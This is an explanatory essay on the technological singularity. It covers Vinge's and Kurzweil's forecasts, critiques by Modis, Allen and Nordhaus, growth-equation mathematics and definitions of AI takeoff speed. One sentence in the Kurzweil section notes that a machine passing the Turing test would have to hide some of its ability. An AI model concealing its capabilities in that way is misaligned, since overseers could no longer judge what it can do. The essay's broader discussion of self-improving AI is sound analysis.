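The result may still be predictable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games. Its moves are so subtle that the best human players cannot explain them. Yet the writer would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together and making one move a day, won one. Nobody has run this match, but few chess players would bet against that outcome.

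That confidence rests on knowing that the program is playing to win, that it is much stronger than its opponents, and that neither side can change the rules. In some variants of chess, the player who loses all their pieces wins. A spectator who did not know which game the program was playing could not predict the result, even though the program's strength would still make it nearly certain. Chess players also know all the rules of their game, whereas nobody has a complete list of what chemistry or computer security permits, and a superhuman agent could do something that no human had thought of. Chess therefore makes outcomes look somewhat easier to predict than they would be in the real world.

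Total unpredictability is harder to defend. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. One participant, Finney (1998), argued that even if we were like ants compared with these later minds, we could still draw some simple conclusions about their behaviour, much as ants can predict some of ours. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from general principles of selection and evolution might be an example.

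Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing list message, reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge still liked the word. Hanson complained that the remaining claim amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and that Vinge would not defend his views on how fast those changes would come. After the debate, the word still appeared in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of one of Vinge's talks, which says Vinge expects a transformation so profound that its other side is "unknowable".

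### What unpredictability does to forecasts of disaster

If nobody can predict anything about life after superhuman AI, then nobody can predict that it will be terrible. Human extinction is a forecast, just as the end of disease is, so a writer who dismisses the optimists by citing total unpredictability also gives up the grounds for a warning. Treating the unknown as a reason for caution still requires a judgement about the future, because caution only makes sense if disaster is likely enough to be worth avoiding.

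Vinge did not follow the strong reading himself. He thought human extinction was possible but perhaps not the scariest outcome, since the new order might keep minds like ours as specialised components. In the best case he could imagine, humans would become their own successors and could live as long as the universe. He compared people to someone setting off an avalanche, free to choose the initial conditions even if the right "guiding nudge" is unclear. That freedom is useful only if some nudges predictably lead to better results than others.

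The more modest reading makes a better case for concern. If people can foresee that a system will get most of what it aims at, but do not know what it aims at, they face a wide range of outcomes, some very bad, with little chance of correcting a mistake afterwards. Good's remark that the sign of the machine's value is uncertain describes this position well. That uncertainty is a reason to find out what AI systems aim at while people can still change it.

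### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil assumes the opposite, that the broad course of technology can be predicted from past trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expected exponential change to bring something like 20,000 years of progress, at the 2001 rate, in the twenty-first century. He added that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially, which would make growth super-exponential.

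Kurzweil argues that growth is exponential because technology supplies the tools for making better technology. In a short statement of his law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while their successors used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation's design. Like Good, he describes a feedback loop, but his applies to a whole industry and doesn't need a superhuman machine to start.

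The main evidence is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil plots this amount from 1939 to 2023, adjusted for inflation, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. Cruder estimates for electromechanical calculators extend the trend back to the 1880s, well before the transistor, so Moore's law accounts for only part of it. Kurzweil expects other technologies to continue the trend when transistors can shrink no further. When he wrote, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, which means the amount had doubled about every sixteen months for some eighteen years. Vinge had named a levelling-off as a sign that there would be no Singularity, and it did not happen.

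Cheap computing alone is not enough for intelligence, so Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, estimated both the computing power needed and the time needed to develop the software. He estimated that reproducing the functions of the human brain would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and used the higher figure to be safe. For the software, he expected scientists to work out the principles behind the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

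### 2029, 2045 and the merger

Kurzweil has given two dates, which people often confuse. The earlier is 2029. In a 1999 book he predicted that by then a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing in text so well that people could not tell it from a human. Turing never specified how to run the test, so Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, who have a bet about it, agreed on a demanding set of rules. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader version of the prediction, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

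Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity will come in 2045 and will change people themselves. He expects nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. AI would then extend human minds rather than compete with them. By 2045, people would have extended their minds "many millions-fold".

In another statement that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, Kurzweil puts the figure at a billionfold. If "many millions" means ten million, the two figures differ by a factor of a hundred, and growth by that factor takes almost nine years at one doubling every sixteen months. Kurzweil gives 2045 as the date with both figures, which suggests that the curve does not closely determine the date.

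The merger matters for the question of control because people who have become part of the AI cannot simply lose control to it. But Kurzweil expects a machine that passes the test in 2029 to go far beyond the best humans in most fields. To pass as human, it would even have to hide some of its ability. He doesn't expect people to connect their brains to the cloud until the following decade, so for several years they would live with machines more capable than themselves, without the protection of the merger.

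In his 2024 book, Kurzweil keeps the law, the merger and both dates, and says the world is on schedule. His tone is more urgent. In 2005 he wrote that humanity was in the early stages of the transition, and he now writes that it is entering the culmination. He cites language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which can turn ordinary instructions into computer code. He remains an optimist, though he writes that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question".

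Kurzweil's account of the word "singularity" has also shifted a little. In the 2006 response to the writer Kevin Kelly, he said that the metaphor came from a black hole's event horizon, not a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon was difficult but not impossible. In 2024 he used the metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical change "with our current level of intelligence". This is close to Vinge's view, except that Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and so improve their minds quickly enough to adapt as the change happens.

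### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's 2005 book supports the law with graphs of great events since the big bang, which arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had compiled the data, became one of the book's harshest critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) objected that there were fewer independent sources for these milestones than the 15 Kurzweil counted. Modis had added the dates to one of the lists himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some entries came from a biology professor's class assignment, and the fifteenth source was the average of thirteen of the others.

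The choice of milestones can also be biased, because people remember recent events better than old ones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls being told that he should have listed Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether anybody would remember either of them in a thousand years. If events seem less important the longer ago they happened, a list made in any century will show more milestones near the present, and the apparent acceleration may be an effect of memory.

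Extending the milestones into the future also gives absurd results. Modis assumed that every milestone is equally important and measured the change each one brings by how soon the next one follows. A fitted exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 a new one would arrive every six days, and within a year after that change would become infinite. An S-shaped curve, which fitted the data slightly better, put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078.

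Kurzweil had already rejected a similar extrapolation in his reply to Kelly. He called it "utterly invalid" to extend a line on a graph whose time axis is logarithmic, and wrote that such graphs show only that acceleration has occurred. The objection to extrapolation therefore does not undermine his date of 2045, which rests mainly on computing power. But his reply does not answer the point about memory, which also casts doubt on the past acceleration. This makes the milestones weak evidence for a law covering all of history. The price of computing is much better evidence, since it does not depend on what anyone remembers.

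Modis also objected more broadly that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Natural growth follows a logistic curve, X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The growth rate is proportional both to the amount already grown and to the room left below the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so a good exponential fit to early data does not rule out a ceiling. Modis also pointed out that computing power per dollar is a ratio of performance to price. If each follows an S-curve, the ratio may grow faster than either for a time, but no law guarantees that this will continue.

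Modis reports two replies by Kurzweil. The first is that particular technologies level off, but new ones take over, so a chain of small S-curves continues the overall trend. The second is that the final limit lies so far beyond the Singularity that it makes no practical difference. Modis answered that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

So the dispute is about where the ceiling lies, and Modis's argument about that is weaker. He tried to estimate it from what Kurzweil calls the "knee", where an exponential begins to look explosive. Modis argued that in past cases the knee came at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling, so computing power could grow less than a hundredfold after 2045, whereas Kurzweil expected it to grow by about 26 more powers of ten. But Modis had just shown that an exponential has no objective knee, because its apparent position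 depends on the scale of the graph. His own figure for the knee of world population was either 8 or 28 per cent of the ceiling, depending on whether the population explosion began in the seventeenth century or around 1950.

Modis's forecasts have not done well either. He expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold after 2012. Intel's largest processor then had about three billion, and Thorstad's figure for the best chips of 2022 is 114 billion. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and Europe to reach a ceiling of 33 per cent within ten years, but according to Kurzweil, social media and smartphones connected most of the world's people by 2024. A logistic law is little help in forecasting if nobody can find the ceiling until growth has visibly slowed.

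Modis was right that an exponential curve has no knee, though. Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects still change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million nodes changed the world. This reply is sensible, but it makes the knee a fact about society, which a graph of computing power can't show. The knee's date has also moved. In 2006 Modis understood Kurzweil to place it at about that time, while in the 2024 book Kurzweil has the world entering "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s.

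Other critics pointed to technologies that had stopped improving. In a reply on Edge, Kurzweil restricted his claim to the processing and movement of information. Transportation, he said, had reached the top of an S-curve, partly because communication had taken over many of its purposes. The restricted law fits the record better but no longer covers technology in general. The merger of humans and machines needs more than information technology, because cheaper computing helps with only part of the work of connecting machines to living brains.

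### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the inference from better hardware to machine intelligence in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Researchers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that none of these would succeed by 2045. He argued that brain science advances irregularly and is slowed by a "complexity brake", because the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The brake also slows AI research, he argued.

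In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He had addressed the brain's complexity five years earlier. Kurzweil reasoned that the genome contains the brain's design and holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, so the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. Even if this is right, a short description can be very hard to find, just as a password of only a few characters can be hard to guess.

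Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen had partly anticipated this by arguing that even with good scans, the modellers would need to know how the brain's parts behave.

AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not offered enough evidence for anyone to judge the argument. Showing that progress will fall short of a given point by a given date requires measuring both the rate of progress and the distance left to cover.

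The language models that Kurzweil cites in 2024 came from one of the routes Allen listed, building from scratch. Their makers used machine learning on huge amounts of text and did not wait for neuroscience. The brain's complexity has been much less of an obstacle to AI than Allen supposed. But Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up better than his account of how people would get there, because he expected much of the software to come from studying the brain, region by region, by about now.

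### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often points to his past forecasts. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reports that he scored his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because they came true in 2010 or 2011, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total.

That is a high score, but he graded the predictions himself, and some of them were vague. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 "computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas. Read literally, the forecast was wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that if such claims are read loosely, to mean only that digital devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular, they are not impressive predictions. More generally,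 it complains that his clearest successes are often unoriginal and that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". The bet with Kapor is a fairer test because it has a date and rules.

### A date on the far side of the wall

Allen and Greaves began their article by attributing to both Vinge and Kurzweil the view that superhuman machines would be "so incomprehensible to us that we cannot even rationally guess" how our lives would change. *The Singularity and the economy* (2011), a thread on the website MetaFilter, quotes the passage. This view matches Vinge's stronger statements, but Kurzweil thinks people can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity and has written several books that do so.

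Vinge and Kurzweil hardly disagree about the period up to the arrival of superhuman AI. Both base their dates for it on the steady improvement of hardware, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls just inside Vinge's window. The event Vinge called the Singularity is much closer to what Kurzweil predicts for 2029 than to what he predicts for 2045.

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about what happens after that. Kurzweil extends the same smooth curve for another sixteen years, through a decade in which he expects AI to be improving itself. Vinge held that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, "that progress will be much more rapid", so the old curve would no longer apply, as Yudkowsky also argued. Computers have helped to design their successors for decades and the curve has stayed smooth, which Kurzweil could cite in reply. But people did most of the thinking in those decades, and they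 thought no faster at the end than at the beginning. If the price of computing does keep falling at its old rate through the 2030s, with superhuman AI working on it, that will be evidence for Kurzweil's method and against both Vinge's break and Good's explosion.

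## What a singularity is in a model of growth

One equation can describe both Kurzweil's steady percentage growth and the faster progress that Vinge expected:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant that scales that speed. The exponent r sets how strongly the speed depends on A. With r = 0, the speed is constant, so A rises in a straight line. With r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and with r = 2, it quadruples the speed. The table assumes that A starts at 1, k is 1, and time t is in years.

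| r | A after t years | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 999 years | 999,999 years | never |
| 1/2 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 61 years | 1,998 years | never |
| 1 | e^t | 6.9 years | 13.8 years | never |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 years | 0.999999 years | 1 year |

With r = 1, A grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 years forever, and no date is special. The apparent knee that Modis and Kurzweil argued about depends on the scale of the graph. If we define the knee as the point where the curve reaches 5 per cent of its final height, it comes at year 7 on a ten-year graph and at year 2 on a five-year graph.

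With r = 2, the first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth. These times add up to one year, so the curve doubles infinitely many times before t = 1, where it has a finite-time singularity. Mathematicians call this growth hyperbolic. Every r above 1 produces a singularity, but it comes later the closer r is to 1, and with r = 1.01 it comes after 100 years.

Whether a growth curve has a singularity may matter little at first. Of the curves in the rows for 1 and 1.1, only the second ever becomes infinite, but they reach 1,000 within two years of each other.

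### Where an exponent above 1 could come from

Economists have a standard model of research in which ideas get harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord applies it to AI in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In this model, the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β is positive and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential because the exponent on A is below 1.

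The result changes if AI systems do the research. Let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research a given stock of chips can do. Research labour is then proportional to A, and the exponent becomes r = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity show that β is positive, but not whether β is larger than λ.

Ord adds that this kind of growth is really a "labour explosion". The model describes a growing workforce of equally intelligent AI researchers and leaves out any gain in their intelligence.

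### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, gave an early example. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. AI systems then take over the research, and they run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings are complete within four years. The eleventh would take 17 hours and the twentieth two minutes, and each would require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of chips in that time.

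Solomonoff (1985) used more cautious figures in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. The date of the singularity depends on how much society spends on artificial researchers. If it spends enough in the first year to match the whole human community at the starting price, the size of the combined community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years.

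Solomonoff did not believe the infinity that his equations predicted. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and that the doubtful part of his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He still thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. He compared the effect to getting relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, rockets, fission power and large computers all in a single year.

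### The population that should have become infinite

One hyperbola has already reached its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of a population. The three authors suggested that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome its difficulties better and grow faster. Their best fit was

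N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the number of people and T the number of years left until a date late in 2026. In the growth equation this corresponds to an r of about 2.01. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, over a period that included several technological revolutions.

The title of their paper in *Science* gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way.

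The formula stayed accurate for about three decades and began to falter only around 1993, according to Alan MacEachern, a historian whom Gibbs also interviewed. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, while TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion. The United Nations expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying, but a UN forecast suggests* (2026). A model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague has it peaking earlier, at 9 billion in 2056, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻.

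Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The formula doesn't allow for this, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to reduce the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says the larger point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves.

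Economic history suggests why the curve failed when it did. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) notes that growth in world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and extra output no longer led to more people. AI systems that could do research would restore this loop, because extra output could buy more of them. But the population curve was based on two thousand years of data, far more than anyone has about AI, and it still failed when one link in the loop changed.

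### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of equations that raise A to a fixed power. To see why, replace A^r with any positive function f(A). Each small rise in A takes a time equal to the size of the rise divided by the speed, f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

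t* = ∫ dA / f(A)

If the total is finite, t* is the date of a singularity. If the total is infinite, A may grow very fast but never becomes infinite.

If f(A) = A × log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. Even so, A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If A starts at 2, it is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 million billion after four.

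Such cases are rare among continuous equations. Ord imagines that each AI researcher's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. That would produce exactly A × log A, but duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily change that formula. He would consider the possibility barely worth mentioning if improvement really were continuous.

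### Generation time

Improvement comes in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one in which each round raises A to A + f(A), and asks how long the rounds take.

If f(A) = A^2 and A starts at 1, the first five rounds bring A to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and the sixth takes it past ten trillion. If each round lasts a year, A is 2 at the end of the first year, while under the continuous version of the same rule it would already be infinite. The stepwise A stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount.

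This argument still works if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never take less than some fixed time, even if that is only a minute. Such a minimum rules out a singularity no matter how much each round achieves.

A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, all fit into two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, do not fit into any finite period because their sum grows without limit. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to an infinite one.

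He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take 25 months, but this loop has no singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity a little over 100 years after the start, but a year before that date A has risen by only about 461. Anyone who lived through the first two years of both loops would call the first one the explosion.

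Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of its research ability, and the improvements would probably run out quickly if nothing else changed.

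If there is a floor, he expects growth to pass through several phases. For example, if each round raises A by 50 per cent, and AI systems gradually shorten the round from a year to a month, growth climbs from 50 per cent a year to about 130-fold a year. This phase is super-exponential. Once rounds cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at the faster rate. Later it levels off as A nears some ceiling. The type of chip, the type of algorithm or a shortage of training data might impose a ceiling below the highest possible intelligence.

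Ord suggests that regulators could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems sensible because generation time is easier to define than intelligence, and a company would know its own without running new tests.

### Infinity as an effect of the measure

So far A has been an unspecified measure of capability. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The share of tasks it gets right rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent in ten months. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinity after ten. If A is the average number of tasks between failures, it follows the growth equation exactly, with r = 2. It reaches a mathematical singularity at ten months, when the system merely stops making mistakes on tasks of that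 kind.

Physicists have had the same difficulty with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The description also contains a singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

Ord applies the point to the time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress from the evaluation organisation METR. It measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human professional. Ord regards the time horizon as somewhat like the time between failures, and it could go to infinity if a system became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in METR's tests, even if it still lacked creativity or learned much more slowly than people do.

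If A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, though far more gradually. The choice between chess ratings and odds of winning therefore determines whether progress in chess looks linear or exponential, but it cannot create or remove a singularity. Only a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, can do that.

### What measurements cannot settle

Whether a singularity lies ahead depends on the whole future course of f(A) or of the generation times, but a laboratory can measure only the part it has already been through. For example, the progress of two AI systems might follow r = 2 until A reaches 1,000, after which the first continues as before and the second slows to exponential growth. Their records up to that point would be identical, so nobody could determine from them which system has a singularity ahead.

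Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Someone who knew only the standard equation would conclude that growth was hyperbolic. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 310-fold, but it would not reach infinity at any finite date, however long the pattern continued.

He accepts that finding that a doubling of capability more than doubles the pace of progress is some evidence for explosive growth, and that the opposite finding is some evidence against it. But the behaviour of these models changes sharply around the threshold, and measures of intelligence are rough. A company that estimated r at 1.05, give or take 0.2, would have learned very little about whether to expect explosive growth.

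### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy as a whole. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) starts from the objection that cheaper computing does not by itself make an economy grow faster, because people cannot eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how readily firms replace those inputs with computing as it gets cheaper, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, computing takes a smaller and smaller share of spending as its price falls, and further progress in computing eventually hardly affects growth. If it is above 1, computing comes to dominate production and growth accelerates.

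In his simulation the elasticity is 1.25 and the technology improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, growing by 200 per cent a year in year 80, although by then nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

Nordhaus calls this outcome a Singularity, although output in his model stays finite at every date. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output grows faster than exponentially, much as in the A × log A case. For practical purposes, he dates the Singularity to when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. He then compares six predictions with US data that mostly end in 2014 or 2015.

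| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable difference from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
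| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | A rising share, though far from dominant | Positive |
| Gains missing from the statistics appear as fast productivity growth in other industries | No broad sign of this | Negative |

The two positive trends are slow. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 if the share keeps rising at its recent pace. Based on the trend in information technology, the date is more than a century away. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near.

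The tests are good evidence that computing had not begun to transform the American economy by 2015, but they are weaker as a forecast. Nordhaus dates the Singularity by extending slow trends in a straight line, yet growth in his own simulation changes little for decades before rising sharply. Robin Hanson also points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore leaves out Good's loop, which could run for some time inside a few companies before it appeared in national statistics. Nordhaus's basic objection is still strong against anyone who infers the growth of the whole economy directly from the price of computing.

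### Infinity and danger

The mathematics supports one part of the popular idea, that feedback can make growth accelerate without any push from outside. In the models, this requires either returns that outpace the growing difficulty of research or rounds of improvement that keep getting shorter. The models also show that accelerating growth does not by itself imply a singularity.

The mathematics does not support a literal infinity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects one. A hyperbola can still describe growth well until growth nears a limit. With r = 2 and k = 1, A reaches a million times its starting level about half a minute before the end of the year, so a limit at that level might make the equation inaccurate only near the end.

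A singularity in a growth model gives even less support to Vinge's limit on prediction. The 1960 formula gives no population for 14 November 2026, but demographers could estimate the population on that day just as well as on any other day.

The absence of a singularity is not very reassuring either. Ord asks what would happen if AI sped up progress tenfold and changed nothing else, so that a curve A(t) became A(10t). The exponent r would stay the same, and an exponential curve would remain exponential. But each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, and he thinks many of the dangers of self-improvement would already be present. A two-year safety study would describe systems twenty years out of date by the old standard.

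## Takeoff speed and its several meanings

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. The term concerns how long people would have to respond, not whether any growth curve reaches infinity. Writers use "fast" and "slow" in several senses, so a takeoff can be fast in one sense and slow in another. They may mean how much calendar time it takes, which depends on the start and end points they choose. They may also mean whether progress is sudden or smooth, whether it happens inside one project or across the whole economy, or whether it appears in AI capabilities or in economic output.

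### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060 has a short timeline and a slow takeoff, while someone who expects human-level AI in 2080 and superintelligence a week later has a long timeline and a fast takeoff. "Slow takeoff" therefore doesn't mean that AI will arrive late, though it sounds that way.

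Timelines and takeoff speed may still affect each other. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) argues that a takeoff is more likely to be slow if it begins soon, because only a handful of companies lead the field now and they can agree to hold back more easily than a larger number could later. The post concedes that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be better still, since people would have more time both before and during it. The argument holds only if the leading companies do coordinate.

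### Bostrom's three classes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the calendar time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, sets out his reasoning as a formula:

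rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, first because a human-level system would attract money and researchers, and later because the system would pass what he called the crossover and do most of the work of improving itself. He thought recalcitrance might well fall, because he expected easy gains from more text and better hardware.

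The guide gives two reasons to doubt this. A system would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, so it would have little left to gain from reading it. The crossover may also be a long way off, because a project reaches it only when its own products supply most of what it needs to make progress. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time and the next improvement arrives barely any sooner.

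The starting point is also hard to identify, because AI surpasses people at different tasks in different years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) remark in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that language models were arguably already human-level by the standards of the older discussion. On that reading, Bostrom's takeoff began some time ago and has already lasted too long to count as fast in his classification.

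Tom Davidson had earlier proposed different endpoints. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could automate all of them. His best guess was that, compared with the first point, the second would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected takeoff to last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. By Bostrom's definition, the same forecast gives a takeoff of a year or less.

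### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

AI Impacts applied this test to the past, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found this only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, probably, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, although nobody has good figures for output that long ago.

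Christiano's slow takeoff is still an intelligence explosion. AISafety.info reports that he considers an explosion very likely and expects growth to become hyperbolic. His main disagreement with people who expect a fast takeoff is about the years before AI becomes extremely powerful. He expects people to build AI that speeds up research by 10%, then AI that doubles its speed, and only later AI that speeds it up tenfold. Each of the weaker systems would change the economy and help build the next.

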